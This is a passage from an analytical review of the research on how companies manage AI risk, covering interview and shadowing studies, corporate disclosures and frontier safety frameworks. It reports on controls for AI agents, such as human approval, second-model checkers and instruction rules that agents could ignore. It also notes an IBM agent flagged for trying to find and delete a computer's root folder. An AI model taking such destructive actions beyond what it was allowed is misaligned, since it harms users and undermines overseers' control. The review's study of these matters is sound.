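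Other figures are also inconsistent. Deng and colleagues report that the interview studies had 12 to 55 participants, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 25.79. Given that range and mean, the standard deviation can't exceed about 20.5. The study by Kallina and colleagues, with ten interviews, falls below the stated minimum of 12. Deng and colleagues also count only two papers from 2019 but cite at least four. The estimate of 2,900 interviewees is therefore rough. These inconsistencies don't change the main picture of a large literature built mostly on interviews with Western participants.

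Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells AI products and created Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose growing use the authors count as progress, and some of the papers they reviewed are their own. But they also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt committees and paperwork without changing what they do, and they doubt that evaluators paid by a company are truly independent. Any influence from Microsoft more likely came through the topics the authors know best, such as fairness toolkits and documentation, than through their conclusions.

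### Is responsible AI research evidence on risk management?

Some responsible AI work is clearly also risk assessment. For example, a bank might check whether its model turns away creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than from another. This check concerns risk as well as ethics, because wrongful refusals harm the applicants and may lead to lawsuits against the bank.

Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into four parts, and the 161 studies contain some material on each. They describe teams that look for possible harms while still defining a product, test it for bias, try to correct the bias they find, and answer to an oversight board. McGee cites the interviews by Rismani and colleagues as a study of risk, and Deng and colleagues include them as a study of responsible AI, so the interviews already belong to both literatures.

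But many of the studies don't describe risk management. A survey showing that developers have heard of fairness, for example, is about awareness. Nineteen of the papers propose new tools or processes for particular uses, many of them designed with practitioners. Those papers may help companies manage risk in future, but designing a tool with practitioners is not evidence that anyone uses it.

The larger gap is in research on decisions. Somebody at the bank has to compare the risk of unfair refusals with the risk of a wave of defaults, decide how much of each the bank can accept, and perhaps stop the launch. Such decisions mostly fall to executives, lawyers, compliance officers and the people who buy AI from suppliers. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to these groups than to engineers, responsible AI specialists and user experience researchers.

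The studies also cover some kinds of company and technology much better than others. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) observe that empirical research has concentrated on commercial technology organisations, and they instead studied people who build and govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Deng and colleagues report that most of the 161 studies deal with older predictive models rather than generative AI, and they call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviews about bias in a recommender system can't show whether a frontier developer would notice dangerous capabilities in a new model, or delay its release if it did.

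### Later interviews that ask about risk

Some researchers have since asked about risk more directly. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who were building AI agents. Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about their own product. In the interview, they ranked five risks they had marked as relevant and explained the order. They then drew a "bow-tie" diagram for a risk their team had tried to reduce. The diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and the developer adds the controls meant to prevent each cause or limit each consequence. Developers have less room to be vague when drawing this diagram than when answering whether their company manages its risks well.

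The developers mostly prioritized risks that threatened the product. Fourteen of the 35 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, and 11 compliance with regulation. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. Twenty-two said controls increased engineering costs, and 15 said they had limited ownership of some risks, for example because another team had built the component. One described regulatory concerns as "not really my concern".

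Many of the controls made the agent less capable or less independent. Developers gave it fewer tools, replaced its open-ended planning with a fixed sequence of steps, or required a person to approve its actions. Others used a second AI model to check the first. Seventeen developers worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on AI. Ten struggled to assess the risks, partly because they had no reliable set of correct answers to test against. McGee heard much the same from financial firms three years earlier.

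Lee and colleagues studied a single company, recruited only developers who had already dealt with these risks, and used three coders who were IBM employees at the time. Their counts show how many developers mentioned a practice, which may be fewer than the number who use it. Seven developers described limiting an agent's autonomy by having users confirm or revise its actions, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

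McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (*Trust and Transparency in AI*, 2025) spoke to 15 people in jobs that the 161 studies seldom cover, including cybersecurity, customer support and marketing operations. They found the participants, all in Ireland or the UK, through their own professional networks. Thirteen raised the problem of companies rushing to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing the risks, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Only three mentioned AI councils or steering committees. Some answers are opinions about companies in general, such as that fines are too low, so it is hard to tell how many of the 13 were describing their own employer.

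Researchers have also begun to consult risk specialists. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), researchers asked 42 AI risk and safety professionals in nine sectors whether and how they monitor risks and incidents. These consultations were partly market research, because their main purpose was to design a method for classifying incidents and find out whether people would use it.

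The claim that evidence is scarce is therefore too broad. Many studies examine how people who build AI describe their work on its risks, at least for fairness and transparency in Western technology companies. Far fewer examine the people who decide which risks a company will accept, and fewer still examine frontier developers. Very few researchers have checked what participants told them against records or direct observation, and almost none have measured whether companies' procedures reduce harm. Deng and colleagues call for longer and more observational studies but expect researchers to have trouble getting access.

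## Studies made inside a company with its permission

Three groups of researchers gained access to a company. One sat in on meetings at a technology organisation, one interviewed developers at IBM, and one interviewed technology staff at Siemens and read internal documents. Only the first group watched people at work, and such observation remains rare. All three relied on a company's goodwill, which affected what they could see.

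### Shadowing meetings at a technology organisation

In 2023 an unnamed technology organisation was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) processes across all its teams. Its governance team had already produced templates, workflows and training modules, and the organisation brought in university researchers to help improve them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers came to work on templates and checklists but found a different problem.

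Between April and November, the researchers observed three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a member of the governance team and a data scientist. They also interviewed two people from the governance team and three data scientists from different projects, and talked informally with two developers. They observed for about 22 hours and took more than 50 pages of notes.

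The governance team coached people, explained the process and followed up, but the data scientists mostly treated the process as paperwork. One of them completed only the part of a system design template about data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to. When the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so that a project involving neither seemed exempt.

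Other methods could easily have missed this. A survey would have recorded that the organisation had templates and training, and the governance team could truthfully have described both in an interview. An interviewer can't find out whether people would raise responsible AI unprompted, because asking about it raises the subject, but an observer can find out by sitting through the meetings. If anything, the presence of governance staff and visiting researchers should have encouraged people to bring it up, which makes their silence more significant.

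Documents alone would also have misled a researcher. One team filled in its templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied, and a researcher with only the files would have counted these as completed assessments. The team's reason came out in interviews, where one developer also said she would use the templates only if the company required it. Observation was most useful in combination with other methods, and together they showed that the company had adopted a process its staff barely used.

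The silence doesn't prove that nobody thought about risk, because people may have discussed it at their desks, where the researchers weren't present. The data scientist who saw no concerns may also have been right, since Nahar and colleagues report no independent assessment of how risky the projects were.

### Stories meant to hold a developer's attention

The researchers concluded that better templates would not help people who saw no reason to fill them in. They built a tool that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short accounts of harm caused by the developer's own system. The stories are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one, a predictive maintenance system delays repairs to a building's accessibility lift because few people use it, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

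The tool writes these stories by pairing types of harm with people the system might affect, including some whom developers tend to overlook. It drafts a story for each pair, asks the model for less predictable versions, and picks the two most severe.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 29 practitioners through LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack community, not from the partner organisation. They advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning, because an advertisement about responsible AI would have attracted enthusiasts. Each participant completed two parts of a Microsoft harm assessment for their own project, the first without seeing any stories. During the second part, some participants saw sticky stories and the others saw ordinary stories of similar length that the model had written from a single prompt.

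Participants who saw ordinary stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first part and 8.3 on the second, while those who saw sticky stories spent 5.4 minutes and 16.6. The sticky-story group also added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 in the other group. The five participants who already championed responsible AI engaged with the task whichever stories they saw.

According to the paper's introduction, sticky stories made people spend ten times more time, but that doesn't match these figures. The sticky-story group spent twice as long on the second part as the other group, and about three times as long as it had spent on the first part. It had also spent less time than the other group on the first part, but the difference between the groups remains large after adjusting for that.

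A longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better risk assessment. The tool selects for severity, so a developer might spend 15 minutes on a dramatic but very unlikely harm and neglect a common one. In a separate check, judged mostly by a language model, 89 per cent of sticky stories counted as relevant, compared with 98 per cent of ordinary ones. In the conference version of the paper, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that people may grow numb to extreme stories, and that drama can obscure slow, structural harms.

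Two months later the researchers wrote to all 29 participants, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as stricter data labelling or recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection. These are self-reports, and participants who had made more changes may have been more likely to reply. It is also unclear whether the stories would have worked on the data scientists who inspired them, who had client deadlines and no researcher asking for their thoughts.

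### Developers of AI agents at IBM

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers about the risks of their own products but did not observe anyone at work. In a questionnaire, developers chose the three principles that most concerned them from a list of eight, which included fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. They then rated the relevance of the risks listed under those three, and the researchers drew five of the relevant risks at random for a ranking exercise. In the hour-long interview, the researchers also asked when the developer's team had last discussed such a risk, which is hard to answer by reciting a policy.

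Besides the threat to the product, developers considered how ready they were to deal with a risk. They ranked a risk higher if nobody knew how to control it, and lower if the fix looked easy or they trusted the system's existing protections. One developer ranked the exploitation of users' trust last because it was "much longer along the road map".

The questionnaire partly explains why job losses seemed to matter so little to developers. Only three developers chose the principle that covers job losses, and only one of those three had job losses among the five risks to rank. That developer ranked them fourth, and the other 34 never ranked them. The developers' choice of principles does suggest that job losses weren't a priority, but the ranking adds almost no further evidence.

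Lee and colleagues also conclude that developers put end-user privacy behind product and business risks, which is more doubtful. The table of participants appears to list each developer's risks in rank order. If so, 13 of the 16 developers who had to rank the leaking of personal, proprietary or confidential information put it first. This category combines customers' data with company secrets, and at least one developer ranked it highly because clients worried about it, so leaks may still have been mainly a business concern. But the developers seem to have taken them more seriously than the conclusion suggests.

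The bank could also draw a bow-tie diagram. Suppose it gives its staff an agent that updates customer records, and the risk in the middle of the diagram is that the agent deletes a record it should have kept. The diagram might contain the following.

| Side of the diagram | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Two tools have similar descriptions and the agent picks the wrong one | Give each tool a narrow, clearly stated purpose |
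| Cause | An employee makes a vague request | Rewrite the request as explicit steps before the agent acts |
| Cause | The agent plans a deletion that nobody wanted | Ask the employee to confirm every deletion |
| Consequence | The bank loses a customer's history | Make deletions reversible |
| Consequence | The error spreads to other systems | Check each tool's output before passing it on |

The first three controls are preventive and the last two are protective. IBM developers described all five, although for different products. For every control, the interviewer asked what difficulties the team had faced and what it had given up.

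The answers show where such a diagram is weak. Some actions can't be undone, so reversibility is a safeguard for only some agents. Developers often wrote their rules into the agent's instructions, which the agent could ignore. On one team, the company's cybersecurity staff had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Thirteen developers found that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and six acknowledged that their controls reduced a risk without removing it. One of these six relied on a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution". Another had to work around a vulnerability in a tool owned by a different team, which did not consider the vulnerability a priority.

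A bow-tie diagram provides unusually detailed evidence of adoption, because a cause with no control beside it is easy to see. It doesn't show how often each cause occurs or each control fails. The developers chose risks that their teams had already worked on, so the diagrams leave out risks that nobody had tackled.

### Five management risks at Siemens

*Successfully Mitigating AI Management Risks to Scale AI Globally* (Hutzschenreuter, 2025), a case study in the journal MIS Quarterly Executive, examines Siemens, a German engineering group with about 312,000 employees and a long history with AI. It draws on 21 interviews from September and October 2024, which lasted about 50 minutes on average. The research team compared the interviews with internal documents and demonstrations of the systems, so it had more than one kind of evidence, unlike McGee and the IBM researchers.

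The case study sorts Siemens's difficulties into five risks and recommends three practices for each. The main ones are as follows.

| Risk | Example | Mitigations claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misjudging opportunities | A competitor profits from a use of AI that Siemens overlooked | Central technology scouts who work with teams in each department; trials before signing contracts |
| Poor training or data | One department doesn't know that another has the data it needs | Bonuses or equipment for staff who share data; a library of reusable model components |
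| Complex tasks and surroundings | New light bulbs in a factory force a camera system to relearn its task | Automatic retraining; stricter checks where failure would cost more |
| Mismanaged stakeholders | Staff distrust a system, or an update breaks company policy | Questions during development that bring in the right specialists; named owners; workshops |
| Dependence on providers and systems | Changing supplier becomes extremely expensive | Two or more comparable suppliers where possible; standard interfaces |

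These are mainly risks to Siemens's success with AI. The first is using too little AI or using it in the wrong places, which few frameworks for preventing harm would include. The list addresses harm to other people mostly through the company's governance policy, which covers fairness, privacy, security and accountability. If the bank used this list, wrongful refusals would fall somewhere between the second risk and the fourth, and might get less attention than a missed opportunity.

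There is some evidence that the practices change decisions. Siemens could not work with certain AI providers on some global projects because the providers did not fully comply with the European Union's AI Act. It also considered an AI tool for monitoring software projects, but instead reassigned responsibilities and made status meetings compulsory. Hutzschenreuter reports that this measurably raised productivity but doesn't give a figure.

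The evidence that the mitigations work is much thinner than the title suggests. All 21 interviewees had worked on projects that Siemens scaled up globally, so the sample leaves out staff who had worked only on projects that failed. Hutzschenreuter says the company learned a good deal from its failed projects. If those projects also had named owners and two suppliers, these practices can't explain why other projects succeeded. The interviewees were mostly AI strategists, technology managers and data scientists. None had a job title in compliance, law or audit, so the sample, like McGee's, lacks the people whose job is to find fault with AI projects.

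### What the companies allowed

The unnamed technology organisation let Nahar and colleagues attend meetings but not record them, so their account depends on notes. All seven authors list Carnegie Mellon University as their affiliation, and none lists the organisation. The university's ethics board approved the experiment with stories, but the authors don't report who in the organisation approved the shadowing. The researchers were there partly to help the governance team, and they describe that team as supportive and hard-working, while the data scientists come across as dismissive. That may be accurate, but they mostly criticise people outside the team they had come to help.

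An internal IBM committee approved the study on condition that the researchers did not collect participants' age, gender or personally identifiable information. Three of the six authors worked at IBM Research during the study. Without these data, nobody can check whether, for example, younger developers saw risks differently, but this is a modest loss for a study of how product teams set priorities.

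A larger gap is that Lee and colleagues did not assess how well IBM's AI Ethics Board and governance software covered the risks of agents. They don't attribute this omission to the committee. Nine developers described agents as too new for organisations to have established practices or resources, and one spoke of "zero resources available". IBM may have had no guidance on agents, or it may have had guidance that these developers didn't know about, and the authors who worked at IBM were well placed to find out which. The difference matters because, as the shadowing study shows, a company can produce plenty of material that its staff ignore.

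Hutzschenreuter reports no formal review by Siemens and no restrictions. One of the four authors is head of finance at a Siemens rail unit, and another spent 30 years at the company and was its chief information officer until 2019. The team shared its findings with Siemens to verify them, which would catch factual mistakes but also gave the company a chance to object to anything unflattering. The case study doesn't report whether Siemens asked for changes.

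Ties to the company can also make interviewees more candid. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI at work, 16 of them at the company that employed two of the researchers. They argue that employees hesitate to discuss unreasonable colleagues or indifferent leaders, especially with people from other companies. Their interviewees knew the research group's reputation, and the researchers left the first part of each conversation unrecorded so that people could raise worries about confidentiality. Many interviewees still asked them not to name the company. The paper doesn't name it, but the two researchers who worked there list Microsoft as their employer.

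An outsider might have heard less from these people, but an insider has to keep working with them and their managers. Evaluators inside frontier developers face a similar problem. Employees do sometimes produce unflattering research. The IBM study, for example, names the company and reports that many of its developers found their own controls unreliable. The Siemens study also names its host and is much more favourable, but Siemens was chosen for its successful projects, which could explain the difference without any pressure from the company.

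### What one firm can show about others

A study of a single firm can disprove a general claim, such as that good templates, training and coaching are enough to make developers assess risks. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues shadowed had all three, and its developers still didn't assess risks properly. But the study can't show how common this failure is, because the researchers could have come across such a company even if only one in ten had the problem. They mention hearing similar stories from colleagues at other organisations, but only anecdotally.

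Interviewing more people at the same firm adds less information than interviewing people at other firms. IBM's developers share a management, a set of tools and an ethics board, so their answers are probably more alike than those of developers at 35 different companies would be. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between firms. If *r* is 0.2, an invented but plausible figure, the 35 developers provide about as much information as 35 ÷ 7.8, or between four and five, developers from separate firms. Interviewing 1,000 developers at IBM would raise that number only to just under five, while interviewing 35 at IBM and 35 at a second company would raise it to about nine.

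This applies to estimates for the whole industry. For a question about IBM, 35 developers from different product teams are a respectable sample, though not a random one.

Companies that let researchers in are probably also unusual. The shadowed organisation wanted to improve its governance, and Siemens had successes to show. If such companies tend to manage risk better than those that refuse, disappointing findings are more informative than good ones, because other firms are likely to be worse. But a company may ask for help because it knows it has a problem, in which case the typical firm might do better than the one studied.

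Duran and colleagues claim only transferability, meaning that people in similar situations elsewhere may find the lessons useful. They did a limited test of this by interviewing six advocates from other organisations, who had "eerily similar" concerns. The researchers found them through personal referrals, so they may have resembled the first group in outlook. Even so, a few interviews at other companies take less effort than negotiating access to a second company, and neither the IBM study nor the Siemens study included any.

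## What 200 of the largest companies say in public

Researchers don't need a company's permission to read what it publishes, so studies of published documents can cover companies that would have refused an interview. For *Unmitigated?*, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland searched the reports, policies and websites of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. An acknowledgement counted even if the company described no response to the risk, but many of the companies didn't meet even this low standard.

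### From 13,999 search results to 539 documents

The team ranked companies by market value on 15 December 2025. It took the top 100 and drew another 100 at random from ranks 101 to 1000. In January and February 2026 it ran two keyword searches on each company's website, keeping up to 80 results per company. It also collected each company's latest annual report and used AI agents to look for documents elsewhere, such as on subsidiaries' websites.

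A language model screened the 13,999 search results and recommended which to keep, but a person made the final decision. In a test on 86 results, the model's recommendations matched the human decision 80 per cent of the time. The team ended up with 539 documents. It reports selecting 637 and dropping 89 that were duplicates, outdated or unreachable, which would leave 548, but the difference of nine is too small to matter.

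The next step was coding, which means sorting passages into categories so they can be counted. Software searched the documents for 165 terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "prompt injection", and extracted 7,085 passages. A second language model judged whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the 24. To test the model, people independently coded a sample of 500 passages.

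The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, the model's agreement with the human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, while the human coders' agreement with one another ranged from only 0.43 to 0.72. The model was therefore about as good a coder as a person, but people often disagreed about what counts as an acknowledgement.

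A person then reviewed the evidence for every company and every risk. The reviewer worked from the model's classifications, so they were probably better at catching false alarms than omissions. Searching in English may also have caused omissions, since 26 of the companies have their headquarters in China and 11 in Japan. A fluent reader searched seven Chinese documents by hand, but the team could still have missed what a company said about AI risk if it discusses the subject mainly in Chinese or Japanese.

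In June 2026 the team emailed the 178 companies it had found addresses for and invited them to correct the record. The email reached 173 companies, and 16 replied. The other 157 may have agreed with the record, but it is at least as likely that nobody responsible for AI read the email.

### Estimating for 1,000 companies from 200

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The team estimates that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70 per cent.

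The second figure, 62 per cent, is weighted to represent 1,000 companies. Each company in the top 100 counts once, while each of the 100 drawn from lower ranks counts nine times because together they represent 900. Since 32 of the top 100 were silent, the figure implies that about 65 of the 100 lower-ranked companies were too: 32 + (9 × 65) = 617, or about 62 per cent of 1,000.

A standard calculation from those 65 companies reproduces the published interval, so the interval accounts only for sampling error. Missed documents add further error, which can only make companies look more silent than they are.

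The weights also let a single company strongly affect the estimate for a rarely mentioned risk. An estimated 0.9 per cent of the top 1,000 companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers race ahead at the expense of safety. That estimate comes from one company, the publisher Wolters Kluwer, whose e-book on responsible AI warns that some vendors may be tempted to cut corners.

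### What the acknowledgements are about

Companies acknowledged discrimination more often than any other risk, with 41 per cent of the top 100 doing so. The next most common were weapons and cyberattacks (35 per cent), fraud and scams (29 per cent), loss of privacy (26 per cent) and the devaluation of human creativity (25 per cent). Technology and media companies in the top 100 acknowledged about seven risks on average. The group that includes mining, construction and most manufacturing averaged fewer than one.

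Some of these categories sound broader than the statements in them. PepsiCo counts as acknowledging "weapons and cyberattacks" because it warned investors that attackers could use AI to write better malware against it. Google counts equally for describing a risk from its own products, that its models might help someone carry out a cyberattack. The published examples for the devaluation of human creativity include Qualcomm's concern that it might lose intellectual property rights by using AI, which has little to do with what happens to artists.

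Other acknowledgements are much closer to risk management. L'Oréal's code of ethics includes an example of a tool that recommends skin products but works less well on some skin tones. The brand plans to offer the tool only to certain consumers, but under the code, a tool that doesn't serve all consumers should not go on the market. The example includes a fault, the people it affects and a response. A bank would do the equivalent if it published guidance on what staff must do when its credit-scoring model is less accurate for some groups of applicants. Only 10 of the 21 largest financial companies acknowledged discrimination by AI.

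Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of these (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15 per cent), Google and IBM, acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals or values of the people who design or use them. Google said in 2024 that protection against misaligned AI might require additions to its safety framework, so it had not yet described a full response.

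These percentages are weak evidence about frontier developers. The 13 companies include AMD, Salesforce and China Mobile, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were left out because they weren't publicly traded. The team also excluded model cards, which developers publish about individual models, because it was studying companies rather than products. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would be counted as not discussing it. Researchers who grade frontier developers' safety frameworks fill some of this gap.

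### Comparing companies with 272 experts

A company's silence about a risk is worrying only if the risk matters, so the team compared its results with a survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

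For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody introduces new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They also rated how vulnerable each sector was and how responsible different kinds of organisation were for dealing with each risk.

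The table shows the experts' answers under the first assumption alongside the companies' acknowledgements. The first five risks are the ones experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Experts' probability of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 54% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0% |
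| False information | 52% | 16% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 50% | 0% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% |

Across 23 risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16. The confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so companies may acknowledge severe risks less often than others, or slightly more often. Experts thought discrimination and misalignment were about equally likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm, yet far more developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination. One possible reason is that discrimination has long been illegal, so company lawyers know how to write about it. Another is that a developer that warns of misalignment is describing a possible fault in its own product.

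Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge risks to which their own sector was vulnerable. In the top 100, each extra point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale went with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the chance of acknowledgement. Even so, companies in sectors that experts called extremely vulnerable to a risk did not acknowledge it 77 per cent of the time. The team found no apparent link between how responsible a company was for a risk and whether it acknowledged that risk.

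The experts' probabilities are a rough benchmark. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other criteria, so an expert who gave a risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of financial losses. Treating those two thresholds as equal would value a life at about $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They also point out that the participants were not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

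The experts' judgments are also hard to compare with annual reports, because the experts considered harm to the world, while companies write the reports for investors. A supermarket can do little about the concentration of power, so it has hardly neglected its duties by not mentioning it. The comparison by responsibility is fairer in principle, but for general-purpose developers it rests on those 13 companies.

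The two studies share most of their core team and a list of risks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both and reviewed their designs. The researchers report that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. The bank is not among the 200 companies, although its competitor National Australia Bank is. The MIT groups behind *Unmitigated?* also receive money from some companies in the sample, which the funding statement does not name. The team has published its data and code, so readers can check the coding.

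### Forty-three per cent of American filings

Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One section lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024.

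The filings show a trend over time, which the single snapshot of 200 companies cannot. They also cover companies far too small for the global top 1,000, yet 43 per cent of them mention AI as a risk, compared with an estimated 38 per cent of the top 1,000 that acknowledge one. This is probably partly because the two studies counted different things. A company that tells investors it might lose customers to a rival with better AI has mentioned AI as a risk, but that risk is not among the 24 in *Unmitigated?*.

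Companies mostly disclose such business risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 filings. These came from the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks (such as the cost of complying with new laws), eight on competition, and five on risks to society. None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses, dangerous capabilities or environmental harm from AI.

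Much of the wording was vague and could have appeared in any company's filing. The large technology companies also tended to attribute harm to others. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI. Companies rarely acknowledged their own part in creating such risks.

The law helps to explain this pattern, because a company has to disclose only what is material to its business. A bank would need to mention wrongful refusals if they might lead to expensive lawsuits, but not simply because they harm applicants. Misleading filings can lead to penalties, which makes outright falsehoods less likely. But shareholders have sued companies for failing to warn about AI risks, so a cautious lawyer has reason to add a general warning whether or not anyone at the company manages the risk. Some of the rise from 4 to 43 per cent may reflect lawyers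 copying one another. In 2024, 26 per cent of companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the description of their business.

### Silence can hide work, and disclosure can replace it

*Unmitigated?* found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported a measure to reduce AI risk, while 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three companies described a precaution without naming a risk. The team had hoped to match measures to risks, but companies rarely gave enough detail. Coders also often disagreed about what kind of measure a passage described.

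German companies provide clearer examples. In a 2026 study, *Towards AI Governance in DAX40*, Obermann, Lupp and Wilkens analysed 95 documents from the 40 companies in Germany's main share index. They collected the documents in late 2023 and updated the collection a year later, after the European Union's AI Act came into force, but found no significant difference between the two dates. They looked for eight criteria of responsible AI, including explainability, accountability and the prevention of job losses, and sorted the companies into three types.

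| Type of self-regulation | Companies | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Non-codified | 21 | No AI guidelines, though some mention training, partnerships or other measures |
| Symbolic-technical | 8 | Brief principles, mostly about the technology |
| Comprehensive socio-technical | 11 | Detailed principles that also cover staff and organisation, with explanations of how to apply them |

Six of the 21 companies without public guidelines said they had internal ones. Beiersdorf, which makes Nivea, reported that it had issued binding rules on generative AI to all its employees. A researcher who counted only published guidelines would record Beiersdorf as having none. More than six of the 21 may have internal rules, since companies have no obligation to mention them.

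The study examines each company more closely than a yes-or-no code allows, but its types depend heavily on judgement. Airbus touches on six of the eight criteria and is classed as symbolic-technical, while SAP covers four and is classed as comprehensive because it explains its principles more fully. SAP may explain more because it does more, or because it sells software to customers who ask about AI and so has more reason to write about it.

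Obermann and colleagues put Siemens in the symbolic-technical group based on its sustainability report. Hutzschenreuter's case study, which is slightly later and perhaps too favourable, describes named owners for AI systems and suppliers that Siemens ruled out for legal reasons, so the company appears to have done more than its public documents showed. Obermann and colleagues themselves conclude that only looking at internal processes can show whether self-regulation works.

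The opposite problem is symbolic disclosure, in which a company publishes statements about a risk to look responsible while changing little or nothing. *Unmitigated?* cites research that found companies doing this in environmental reporting. A bank's communications department could publish a page on fairness in AI without telling the staff who run the bank's credit-scoring model. Document coding would credit that bank with acknowledging discrimination as a risk, but would give no credit to a bank that reviewed every borderline refusal and never wrote about AI.

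Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international framework, 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round, and reviewers found the answers general and hard to verify. A May 2026 revision has more precise questions, but a company can still describe its risk management without naming any risk it faces. The team wants large companies to report on a few common risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role in AI, and to state which measure addresses which risk. It hopes AI reporting will develop as climate reporting did, where compulsory disclosure led companies to cut emissions. Matching measures to risks would make empty statements harder to write, though a company could still describe a measure that its staff ignore.

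How much an investor can learn from a company's acknowledgement of a risk depends on how often well-managed and badly managed companies acknowledge it. Suppose that 40 per cent of companies manage discrimination by AI well, and that 60 per cent of these acknowledge the risk, compared with 30 per cent of the companies that manage it badly. Of 1,000 companies, 420 would acknowledge the risk, and 240 of those would manage it well. A company that acknowledged the risk would therefore have a 57 per cent chance of managing it well, compared with 28 per cent for a company that did not (160 out of 580).

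On these invented figures, an acknowledgement is useful but weak evidence that a company is well managed. If badly managed companies acknowledged the risk as often as well-managed ones, an acknowledgement would be no evidence of good management. None of these document studies can show which case is closer to the truth, because none compared what companies published with what their staff did.

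## Grading the safety frameworks of frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which *Unmitigated?* left out, publish safety frameworks, which contain far more about severe risks than annual reports do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. More appeared after companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve.

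Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Six other companies that had made the Seoul promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

### What a framework contains

Amazon's framework, a fairly simple example, covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Amazon sets a threshold for each and tests a model against the thresholds before release. If the model exceeds one, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards and decide whether to launch.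 Amazon promises not to deploy the model until the safeguards are adequate.

Most of the frameworks share this if-then structure, but their thresholds differ in precision. One of OpenAI's is met when an AI helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Others refer only to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker, without defining the term.

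The bank could write a similar document for its credit-scoring model. Under it, loan officers would review every refusal if defaults exceeded the forecast by more than a fifth in any month, and the bank would switch the model off if the officers couldn't keep up.

### Criteria from aviation and nuclear power

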